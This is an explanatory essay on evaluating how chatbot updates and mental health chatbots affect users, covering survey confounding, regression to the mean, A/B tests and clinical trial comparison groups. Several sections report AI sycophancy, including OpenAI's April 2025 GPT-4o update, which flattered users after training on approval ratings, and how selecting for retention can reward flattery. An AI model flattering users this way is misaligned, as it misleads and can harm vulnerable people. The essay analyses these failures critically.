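The 130 daily users average 7.3 and the other 870 people average 6.4, compared with 7.4 and 6.3 before adjustment in the real survey. So almost all of the difference could appear even if the chatbot had no effect. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more.

Adjusting for loneliness would remove the gap in the invented example. But if chatbots make people lonely and loneliness depresses them, adjusting for it would also remove part of a real effect. Researchers can't distinguish these two situations using a survey that each person answers only once.

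Surveying people twice at least lets researchers measure chatbot use before the outcome. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by the same team, used earlier waves of survey data to imitate a trial of frequent AI use, defined as several times a week or more. Frequent users' depression scores ended up 0.18 points lower relative to other people's, with an interval from −0.94 to 0.59. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding that the earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding". That seems likely, but only 16.3% of participants in the second study returned for the follow-up, and its data end in January 2025, before the GPT-4o update.

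People who use chatbots for company may differ from the average adult. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. Their statistical models adjusted for well-being at the start, age, gender, relationship status, time on the platform, and each person's estimated chance of returning for the second survey.

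None of the three measures at the start had a significant direct association with well-being a year later, but Zhang and colleagues did find an indirect one. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being at that time. Through this indirect association, a user one standard deviation more engaged at the start would end up with well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

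The researchers think chatbots displace time with other people, because the more engaged users spent less time with others in person. But they measured in-person time only in the second survey, together with well-being. A user who lost a job in the spring might feel worse, see fewer friends and talk to the chatbot more, and the data would look the same.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, which gave them a better chance to tell whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse. The results depended on the measure. On a single item about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not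 significantly predict disconnection. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely.

The results change direction depending on the measure and the population, as one would expect if much of the association depends on who takes up chatbots. In a trial by OpenAI and MIT, heavier users fared worse, but this may also reflect who chose to use the chatbot more, because the trial did not assign how much people used it.

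These studies also compare amounts of use rather than versions of the model, which is a problem for a company evaluating an update. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's record of changes and could not say whether its models had changed during their study.

### Why people improve without treatment

A company can also follow the users of one product to see whether they get better. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* for Ash, the mental health chatbot from the safety audit described earlier. Three of the five authors work or used to work for its maker, Slingshot AI. The researchers recruited US adults through ads on Meta's platforms and analyzed 299 who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or on a similar scale for anxiety and who completed at least one follow-up. The average PHQ-9 score was 15.45 at the start, and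 ten weeks later depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, a large effect.

There was no comparison group, and a group chosen for high scores will usually improve without help. A score reflects a person's usual level plus whatever is going on that fortnight, so a cutoff picks up many people at a bad moment. By the next measurement, some of the bad moments have passed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the population's average and spread stay the same, then

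expected score at follow-up = population mean + r × (score at entry − population mean),

where r is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. Suppose that people enroll with an average of 15, that the population mean is 8 and that r is 0.7. Without any treatment, they would average 8 + 0.7 × 7 = 12.9 at follow-up, an improvement of 2.1 points.

If Hull and colleagues calculated their effect size with the standard deviation at entry (4.95), depression in the Ash study fell by about 4.6 points, and regression of 2.1 points would be nearly half of that. The share is uncertain because the right population is debatable. With the US survey's mean of 6.4, regression would account for 2.7 points. But people who respond to an advertisement for a mental health app are probably more depressed than that, and if their mean were 12, regression would account for only one point. A lower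 correlation would increase all three regression estimates.

Regression may therefore not explain the whole improvement, but some participants would also have recovered naturally or benefited from medication or therapy they were getting elsewhere. Hull and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make strong causal claims. They argue that the improvement exceeds what control groups in other studies show, which is a reasonable but loose check because those studies recruited different people under different rules. The gains lasted for 12 months, but this does not help show what caused them, because people who have returned to their usual level tend to stay near it.

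### Before and after an update

The same mistake is easy to make with a model update. Suppose a company picks out users who seemed very distressed in September, releases the update on October 1 and finds the same users calmer in November. Many of them would have been calmer without the update. A company may also act because complaints have peaked, and complaints tend to fall after a peak whatever the company does.

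Measuring all users, not just distressed ones, avoids the first problem but not the others. Mood varies with the seasons, and a widely reported suicide can change what people are willing to tell a chatbot. The mix of users can also shift. Suppose a tenth of users confide in the chatbot every night and average 12 on a distress scale, while the rest average 5. If the update drives away half of those who confide nightly, the average falls from 5.7 to 5.4, although no one feels better. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) could have this problem because it compares reviews of Character.AI across app versions without following individual reviewers.

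An interrupted time series makes better use of the period before the change. The analyst takes many measurements on both sides of the date and fits a line with a possible break in it:

Y = a + bt + cX + LD + SDt + error.

Here t is the number of days since the change (negative before it), and D is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. X is the same measure in a group that the change did not affect. L is the jump at the change, and S is the change in slope afterward. The term bt accounts for any existing steady trend, and cX accounts for seasons and news to the extent that they affect both groups alike.

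*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a more elaborate version of this model to 19 changes in AI companions and general chatbots. It used about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after, with forums about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls. Automated classifiers estimated how many posts expressed distress. For a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10.1%, and the odds for stress rose by 5.8% and then drifted down. The estimated rise for suicidal expression was 11.5%, but the interval included zero.

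Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring how users respond to changes in a chatbot, and some of the changes were safety measures. Half of the 30 events on the researchers' original list had safety or regulatory reasons, including OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations. Suicidal expression jumped more after changes that removed or restricted a way of relating to the companion than after other changes. If that effect is real, a company could make its chatbot's answers score as safer on every offline test and still distress some of the people it meant to protect.

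But Do and colleagues included most kinds of change only if users had reacted badly in public, so the average describes controversial changes and probably overstates the effect of an ordinary one. Angry users may also join a forum after a change, altering the mix of people posting, and a classifier may count "this update is stressing me out" as a symptom. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the change and that nothing else relevant happened at the same time. Do and colleagues note that some changes rolled out gradually or had no precise date, which makes a break in the trend harder to detect.

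A gradual rollout can help a company estimate an update's effect if it knows who got the update when. Suppose it releases the update in Canada in October and in Britain in December. Between September and November, average distress falls from 6.0 to 5.2 in Canada and from 6.1 to 5.6 in Britain, which is still on the old version. Subtracting Britain's fall of 0.5 from Canada's fall of 0.8 gives an estimated reduction of 0.3 from the update. This comparison, known as difference-in-differences, removes any lasting difference between the countries and any influence that changes distress equally in both. When Britain gets the update in December, the company can check whether a similar drop follows there.

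The calculation assumes that distress in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the update. Analysts can check whether it did in earlier months, but not whether it would have continued to. A Canadian holiday or a British news story in November could bias the estimate. So could a decision to start in Canada because distress there had just spiked, which would reintroduce regression to the mean. Companies often have practical reasons for the order of a rollout, but when they don't, they could randomize it, preferably across many small groups of users instead of two countries.

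## A/B tests inside the product

An A/B test randomizes a rollout user by user. Companies that run these tests already have software that assigns users and records what they do, so an A/B test is usually the easiest way for them to get randomized evidence about a behavior change. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model, but the company withdrew the update within days of release.

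### How a company tests a model on its users

Companies usually randomize by user account. Software converts each account's ID into a number unrelated to anything about its owner and uses that number to assign the account to a version, so a user gets the same version every time she opens the app. Randomizing by conversation would yield more data from each person, but a chatbot with memory carries material from one conversation into the next, and a user who used both versions would belong to neither group. Companies also run side-by-side tests, in which a user sees two answers to the same message and picks one. These tests can't measure later effects on the user, because she has read both answers.

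The next choice is how many users get the new version. A new model may have faults, so companies often begin with a small share. If the two groups have n₁ and n₂ users and the outcome has standard deviation σ, then

variance of the estimated difference = σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The precision of an A/B test depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 10,000 users on the new version, enlarging the comparison group from 10,000 to 990,000 only halves the variance of the estimated effect. Even so, the larger test can detect an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations.

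The company also needs a rule for deciding whether to release a change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes Spotify's rule, which uses four types of metrics. Success metrics are those the change should improve. For a guardrail metric, the test has to rule out any worsening beyond a margin the company sets in advance. For a deterioration metric, the company only checks that there is no significant worsening. Quality metrics are for checking that the experiment ran properly.

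The difference between a guardrail and a deterioration metric matters when a test is small. Suppose a company tracks the share of users whose messages show distress and will tolerate a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points. The test shows a rise of 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.0. This result would not be flagged under a deterioration metric, because the interval includes zero, but it would fail a guardrail, because the data are compatible with a rise of 1 point, which is above the limit.

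Tests of chatbots are often short. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day tests of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The primary metrics were the breadth and depth of users' engagement. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Slingshot AI tests new system prompts for its mental health chatbot Ash in cycles of about 48 hours, as Zhu, Smyth and colleagues explain in *SAGE* (2026). After a clinical review, one to three candidate prompts go to users. The company drops any candidate that does worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy. It then adopts the remaining candidate with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who come back the day after. The company keeps the current prompt if no candidate beats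 it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that such ratings can favor agreeable answers. The company believes that the new signal, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

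The update then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, OpenAI looked at measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time with each model before launch thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to these testers' concerns, and released the update.

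*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users. The standout was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

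The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help if people tire of flattery, but a user can be satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that is bad for her. In a later, fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its review, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B test looked good.

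### What the test measured

The test's flaw was its choice of outcomes. Thumbs ratings, preferences and daily return mostly reflect how much people enjoy the answers, and a flattering model can improve all of them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the random assignment failed, and people who got the new model probably liked it better than the others liked the old one. A test with ten times as many users would have shown the same result with a narrower confidence interval, making OpenAI more confident in the same mistaken decision. Outsiders can't examine the test further because OpenAI's accounts don't give its size, length or results.

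The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), argues that the release resulted from mistakes in training and evaluation, and that OpenAI did not set out to hook its users. He also wonders whether the new model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, average approval would have risen because the model was mostly better, and the harm would have been in a minority of conversations that barely affect the average.

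By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy as an outcome in its own right. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main new model a sycophancy score of 0.052 on prepared conversations, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The A/B results are stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures for the October update, because both versions were in use at the same time, so the season and the news affected them equally. But the tests measured only the model's answers, not their effects on users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if a similar grader scored the live answers, it may have missed any subtler kinds of flattery the model had learned.

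Some users disliked the change because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to Fortune, users attached to GPT-4o protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026. These complaints don't show what the average user thought, but they suggest how a less sycophantic model could lose an A/B test decided by user approval.

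### When helping people lowers the metric

Retention can fall because a chatbot has helped. Suppose 2,000 people turn to a chatbot after a quarrel. Half get a version that affirms their side, and half get one that asks how the other person saw it. Suppose also that 10% of those who make up come back to the chatbot the next day, compared with 50% of those who are still angry.

| | Affirming version | Questioning version |
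|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Make up with the other person | 200 | 400 |
| Made up, and return the next day | 20 | 40 |
| Still angry, and return the next day | 400 | 300 |
| Next-day retention | 42% | 34% |

The questioning version doubles the number of reconciliations and loses the A/B test by eight points.

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for using retention as the metric for Ash. The app logs it automatically, whereas symptom questionnaires are a burden and many users don't complete them. People also have to come back before anyone can measure a longer-term benefit. Finally, Ash's more engaged users improve more on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire. The first two points are fair. The third compares heavy users with light ones, and people who are getting better may be more inclined to keep going. It therefore doesn't show whether updates that raise retention also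 reduce symptoms, which is what a company choosing between updates needs to know.

It could find out from its own past experiments. For each of several dozen A/B tests, an analyst would estimate the effect on retention and the effect on an outcome measured months later, and then fit

effect on outcome = a + b × (effect on retention) + error.

If b is clearly positive and the errors are small, retention is a reasonable surrogate for similar updates. The two effects should be estimated on different users, because chance may put unusually cheerful people in one group and raise both estimates. The fitted line may also fail for a new kind of update. For instance, past tests of faster or more accurate models would be a poor guide to the effects of removing flattery.

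The simplest way to measure later outcomes is to survey a random subsample of each group. A company with half a million users in each group could send a short questionnaire to 2% of them, or 10,000 per group. If a fifth reply, it has 2,000 responses per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, and the update may influence who replies. Even so, the survey would have given OpenAI some evidence about how people were doing, at little cost compared with training the model.

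### Novelty and spillover

A change in personality is most noticeable when it is new. Suppose a more complimentary chatbot raises the share of users who return each day by four percentage points in the first two days and by one point in the third week, but lowers it by one point from the second month on. In a 48-hour test, it would look like a clear improvement. Trials lasting several weeks have found that people's early liking for a chatbot can fade. Short tests can also make a change look worse than it is, when people resent losing a version they are used to, as some did when GPT-5 came out. Analyzing new users separately helps because they have no earlier version to miss.

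*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a longer test, with about 6,700 users per group over three weeks. The new model raised the share of users who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned at any time within seven days by 2.60 points. Retention also rose over three and five days, but these results overlap because anyone who returns the next day counts toward all of the longer periods. Time spent in conversation did not change. The retention measures cover only the first seven days, so they can't show whether the gain lasted.

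The usual remedy is a long-run holdout, a small random group that stays on the old version for perhaps six months while everyone else gets the updates. Comparing the two groups shows the updates' combined effect after the novelty has worn off. For a chatbot company, keeping an old model running is expensive, and it is hard to justify if that model is less safe. People who choose to stay with an old model can't replace a holdout. In early 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, according to Fortune, but comparing them with everyone else would mainly show how people who prefer GPT-4o differ from other users.

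Users can also pass the effects of an update on to one another. *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions* (Mata, Meyer and Page, 2026) describes a trial in a university chemistry course, where randomly chosen students received text messages from a support chatbot. No student in the control group asked for access. But in an end-of-course survey, about 30% of respondents who got the chatbot said they had shared its messages with classmates, and 10% of control respondents said they had received messages or related information from their peers.

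If a share s of the control group gets the full benefit in this way, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − s).

With spillover of s = 0.3, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations looks like 0.07, and the test needs about twice as many people to detect it. Randomizing whole groups, such as laboratory sections or families, avoids this but loses some precision, as happened in the Kenyan trial, which randomized clinicians. Mata and colleagues calculated that spillover would have to reach more than half of their control group before randomizing by laboratory section became the better design. Spillover is probably small for chatbots because most people use them alone, but it could be larger for an update that changes how people treat each other. If the new version leads one sister to apologize to the other, both benefit, even if the other is in the control group.

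### Many metrics, many releases

With a thousand metrics, chance alone will produce about 50 "significant" results. Spotify's classification helps limit the harm from these false positives. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* shows that a company needs to tighten the significance threshold only for the number of success metrics to keep false positives in check. One success can be enough to pass, so with five independent success metrics a useless update has a 23% chance of passing by luck. Every guardrail has to hold, so adding more never makes it easier for a useless update to pass, but it does make it harder for a good one. If each of five independent guardrails has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless update, all five will clear it only 33% of the time.

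Choosing the best of several candidates also tends to overstate its gain. Suppose three new prompts are exactly as good as the current one, and chance gives each prompt's measured retention a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On average, the highest of the three measurements will be 0.85 points too high. For Ash, the measured gains of the winning prompts over eight cycles added up to a 29.4% rise in next-day retention. After correcting for this bias, Zhu and colleagues put the rise at 13.2%. Only two of the eight cycles had produced a convincing result on their own.

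Repeated selection also steers the product, whether or not anybody intends it. Suppose a company always releases the best of four candidates on retention, and that r is the correlation between a candidate's effect on retention and its effect on welfare. If the effects follow a bell curve and the tests measure retention precisely, then

expected welfare effect of the chosen update = 1.03 × r × σ,

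where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' welfare effects and 1.03 is how far the best of four lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. If r is 0.3, ten releases improve welfare by about 3σ. If r is −0.2, they reduce it by about 2σ. So selecting for retention is good for users if the updates that bring people back are mostly the useful ones, and companies have published little that would tell outsiders whether they are.

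Lambert reports that the people who train models' behavior at several labs aren't thinking about retention at all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that whether users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT by April 2025. Both accounts may be right despite the apparent conflict, because a release test that rewards retention will favor updates that raise it even if the trainers who proposed them weren't considering it.

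At Meta, Nie and colleagues deliberately select for engagement, which they define as their goal. They also chose some of their training examples with models that predict whether a user will continue the chat within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Elsewhere, selection may begin before any user sees a candidate. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a way to choose which candidates enter an A/B test, using a model trained to predict whether users return within six hours. The paper states that this target is not user welfare, and warns that the method could discard a candidate that would have helped people.

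Each A/B test also compares a candidate only with the current version, which may already be bad. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. A series of updates could each add a little flattery and pass every test. A holdout group would reveal the total increase if someone measured flattery.

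Guardrails for harm can also stop such drift. Ash's sycophancy check excluded one candidate after sycophancy rose roughly fivefold. But guardrails work only for behaviors the company measures, and they often miss rare harms. In a test with 10,000 users per group, only about 15 in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The test would miss a 50% increase in that number about three times in four.

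### An experiment on Koko that measured help-seeking

In-product experiments can measure outcomes that matter more than approval. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports one on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users help them see things differently. Morris co-founded the company.

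Koko used its ordinary A/B testing tool to randomly assign 39,450 new users to a treatment or control group as they opened accounts in August and September 2017. The only agreement the paper describes is the app's terms and conditions. Machine learning classifiers, with human moderators for uncertain cases, then checked posts and flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group. All of them saw a list of crisis services, and the control group then carried on as usual.

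The app asked people in the treatment group how likely they were to use these services. Only 22% chose "very likely", and they also continued as usual. The others saw a menu of common worries and could read a short reply to each. For example, someone worried that calling a helpline would bring the police could read that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

The classifiers flagged only 4% of the users Koko randomized, so comparing all 39,450 would have diluted the effect almost to nothing. Analyzing only the flagged users was safe because both groups had the same app until a user was flagged, so the assignment could not affect who was in the analysis. A chatbot company could copy this design for a feature that starts only after a classifier detects distress. The design would be riskier for testing a retrained model, because the new model may change what people disclose and therefore whom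 the classifier flags.

Five hours later, Koko asked the flagged users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had (ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.46). Only 41% of the flagged users answered, with similar response rates in the two groups. If nonrespondents are counted as not having tried a service, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one extra person seeking help for every 23 in the treatment group.

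The answers are self-reports from the first day or so. They may favor the treatment group, whose members had just told the app how likely they were to seek help and may have wanted to seem consistent. The question alone may have prompted some people to call, and Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the question's effect from that of the replies. They also don't know whether the people who contacted a service felt better or were safer afterward. The classifiers catch about 64% of crisis posts, so the result may not hold for people who express distress less openly.

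Even with these limits, the outcome was an action outside the app that could plausibly protect someone. The follow-up also included a question about whether Koko's bot had done a good job of helping. About three-quarters of respondents rated their experience as good, with no significant difference between the groups. That rating alone would have given Koko no reason to keep the intervention.

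## Clinical trials of mental health chatbots and their comparison groups

In Koko's experiment, the control group kept using the app as it was, so the result measured what one new feature added. Clinical trials of mental health chatbots usually test the whole chatbot. Researchers give some people the chatbot and others something else, such as a place on a waiting list, an e-book or group therapy. The same chatbot can look very effective or useless depending on what the comparison group receives.

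### What the comparison group gets

A person who starts using a mental health chatbot may improve for several reasons. Time brings natural recovery and regression to the mean. Attention, such as daily prompts and questions about her mood, may help. Expecting to feel better can improve her mood, or only her answers on the questionnaire. The conversations may also teach her something useful.

A comparison group lets researchers subtract the effects of whatever it shares with the chatbot group. People on a waitlist get nothing until the trial ends, and then they get the chatbot. People in usual care get whatever treatment they would have had anyway, which for many is none. An attention control takes about as much time as the chatbot and seems worthwhile, but lacks the ingredient researchers want to test. An active control is a treatment researchers believe works, such as group therapy.

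Suppose, with invented numbers, that the depression scores of a chatbot's users fall by 6 points on average. Time accounts for 2.5 points, attention for 1, expectation for 1 and the content of the conversations for 1.5. A well-run trial would estimate the chatbot's effect at 6 points if it controlled for none of the other causes, 3.5 if it controlled for time, 2.5 if it controlled for time and attention, and 1.5 if it controlled for all three.

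| Comparison group | What lowers its scores | Average fall | Chatbot's measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Time (2.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Usual care | Time (2.5), treatment that some people find elsewhere (1) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Attention control | Time (2.5), attention (1), expectation (1) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Active control | Time (2.5), attention (1), expectation (1), content of the therapy (2) | 6.5 | −0.5 |

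Which figure is useful depends on the decision. A health ministry that wants to offer an app where people have no other care can reasonably use the 3.5 figure, since attention and expectation come with the app. A company that claims its therapeutic technique works needs the 1.5 figure. Treating these effects as simply additive is an idealization. For example, people who expect to benefit may use the chatbot more, and then the effects of expectation and content can't be separated.

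Waitlists can also exaggerate an app's effect. Someone who knows she will get the app in eight weeks may put off looking for other help, and so do worse than if she had never joined the trial.

Attention controls are harder to design, because participants have to find them about as convincing as the treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to assessments only. The ChatGPT group could also discuss their problems with a responsive machine, so it is much harder to improve on their results than on those of the assessment-only group. But ChatGPT may give decent advice, and to that extent it is an active control.

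### Why it is hard to blind a conversation

Drug trials can blind patients by using a placebo pill that looks exactly like the drug, so patients don't know which they are taking and expect about the same from either. A trial that compares a chatbot with a waitlist can't blind participants this way, because people on the waitlist know they aren't talking to a chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reviews ten randomized trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. Most of the trials generated their random assignments soundly, but several had a high or unclear risk of bias because of blinding.

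The problem is worse when participants rate their own symptoms, as they did in all the main chatbot trials, because the people judging the outcome then know which group they are in. An interviewer who did not know the assignments could prevent the researchers' hopes from influencing the ratings, but would still depend on what participants said about themselves.

Blinding becomes possible when both groups talk to a chatbot, but two trials of the chatbot Woebot used other comparison groups. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports an unblinded two-week trial with 70 people. According to a review, *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, Woebot reduced depressive symptoms by 0.44 standard deviations compared with a self-help e-book. The review also describes a later trial in which four weeks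 of Woebot were "noninferior" to a clinician-led CBT group, meaning no worse by more than a margin the researchers consider acceptable. But the review found no significance testing in that trial, so the claim is weak.

In a third trial, researchers gave 81 people a version of Woebot with generative AI and 79 people a version that followed fixed rules. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that they chose this comparison to isolate the effect of the generative AI. The trial was double-blind, which the e-book trial could not have been. Participants might still guess which version they have if it keeps offering the same menus. Researchers can check for this by asking participants at the end which version they think they had.

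### Therabot and the waitlist

The 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth, is probably the best known in the field. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used ads on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waitlist.

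The university's announcement, Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), gives an average fall in symptoms of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and a 19% fall in concerns about body image and weight. These percentages describe change among Therabot's users, so they include everything that would have happened anyway. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, gives the depression scores for both groups:

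| | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall after 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| Average fall after 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

After eight weeks, people on the waitlist had improved more than half as much as people using Therabot. If the two groups started at similar levels, Therabot's users improved by between 24 and 29 percentage points more than the waitlist group, depending on which follow-up the announcement used for its 51% figure.

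A difference of 3.5 points is still large, and random assignment makes it good evidence that offering Therabot helped people like the participants more than making them wait. The trial can't show how much of the difference came from the conversations, because Therabot's users also knew they had an experimental AI therapist and received daily prompts, while the waitlist group had no AI therapist and no prompts.

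### A year with a children's book club

The newest large trial found no benefit from Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about maternal and infant health. Norell and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in late 2026. Gallagher reports that they enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the US who were pregnant or had a baby younger than six months. Half got Rosie and half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month.

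After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96). It scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire (−1.05 to 0.59). The trial therefore rules out an average improvement in depression of much more than one point. There was also no detectable benefit for emergency visits, postpartum checkups, contraception or sleep.

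The choice of comparison group may partly explain why Therabot succeeded against a waitlist and Rosie failed against a book club. The book club gave parents something pleasant to do with the baby and optional contact with the study's staff, and Norell and colleagues think it may have reduced the difference between the groups. But Rosie's participants also had few symptoms at the start. Their median PHQ-9 score was 3, so at least half of them could not have improved by 3.5 points, the difference between the Therabot and waitlist groups. Rosie is also primarily a source of health information, and its trial had a much longer follow-up.

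Lack of use is a less likely explanation, because 98.4% of the Rosie group asked at least one question. However, they earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, so some may have asked mainly for the money.

Gallagher calls the book club comparison group an active control, but the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, lists it under "No Intervention". By the definitions above, it is closest to an attention control, though people probably didn't expect it to relieve depression. Because labels can differ like this, readers have to check what the people in a comparison group received.

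The registry entry also describes the trial as open label, meaning unblinded, which may explain an odd result. Among participants who were pregnant at enrollment, the Rosie group reported 1.40 times as many pregnancy complications (1.02 to 1.92). This could be chance, or it could be that people who spend months asking a chatbot about symptoms notice and report more of them. The lack of blinding could therefore have made a harmless chatbot look dangerous, although such bias is usually assumed to favor the treatment.

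### When the comparison is group therapy

In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues compared a chatbot called Kai with face-to-face group therapy as well as a waitlist, which is a stricter test than a waitlist alone. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* describes how they randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks with Kai, to the therapy, or to the waitlist. At the end, the chatbot group's anxiety had improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group's (1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than the waitlist's.

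The main finding is that a chatbot beat human therapists, but its advantage over group therapy for anxiety was nearly identical to its advantage over waiting, which means that group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, gives the average scores. It reports on 977 students, with an almost identical design and results.

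| Average anxiety score (GAD-7) | Start | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

Both comparison groups got worse, and their decline accounts for more than half of Kai's advantage. Exams and Israel's war with Iran that June may have contributed to the decline. Without a comparison group, the estimated benefit would have been less than half as large. Changes that would have happened without treatment can therefore hide a benefit or be mistaken for one, and researchers can't correct for them by assuming that people improve on their own.

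An active control is informative only if the control treatment worked in that trial. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 therapy sessions and 91% called them helpful, so poor attendance doesn't explain the result. Perhaps this kind of group therapy does little for anxiety, or the therapists delivered it poorly. Either way, showing that the chatbot reduced anxiety more than group therapy adds little to the comparison with the waitlist.

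For depression, group therapy did beat the waitlist, by 1.25 points, and Kai beat it by 1.91. Kai's lead over group therapy was 0.65 points (0.01 to 1.30), which was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. This is the clearest example in these trials of how the comparison group affects the result, because the chatbot, the students and the questionnaire stay the same.

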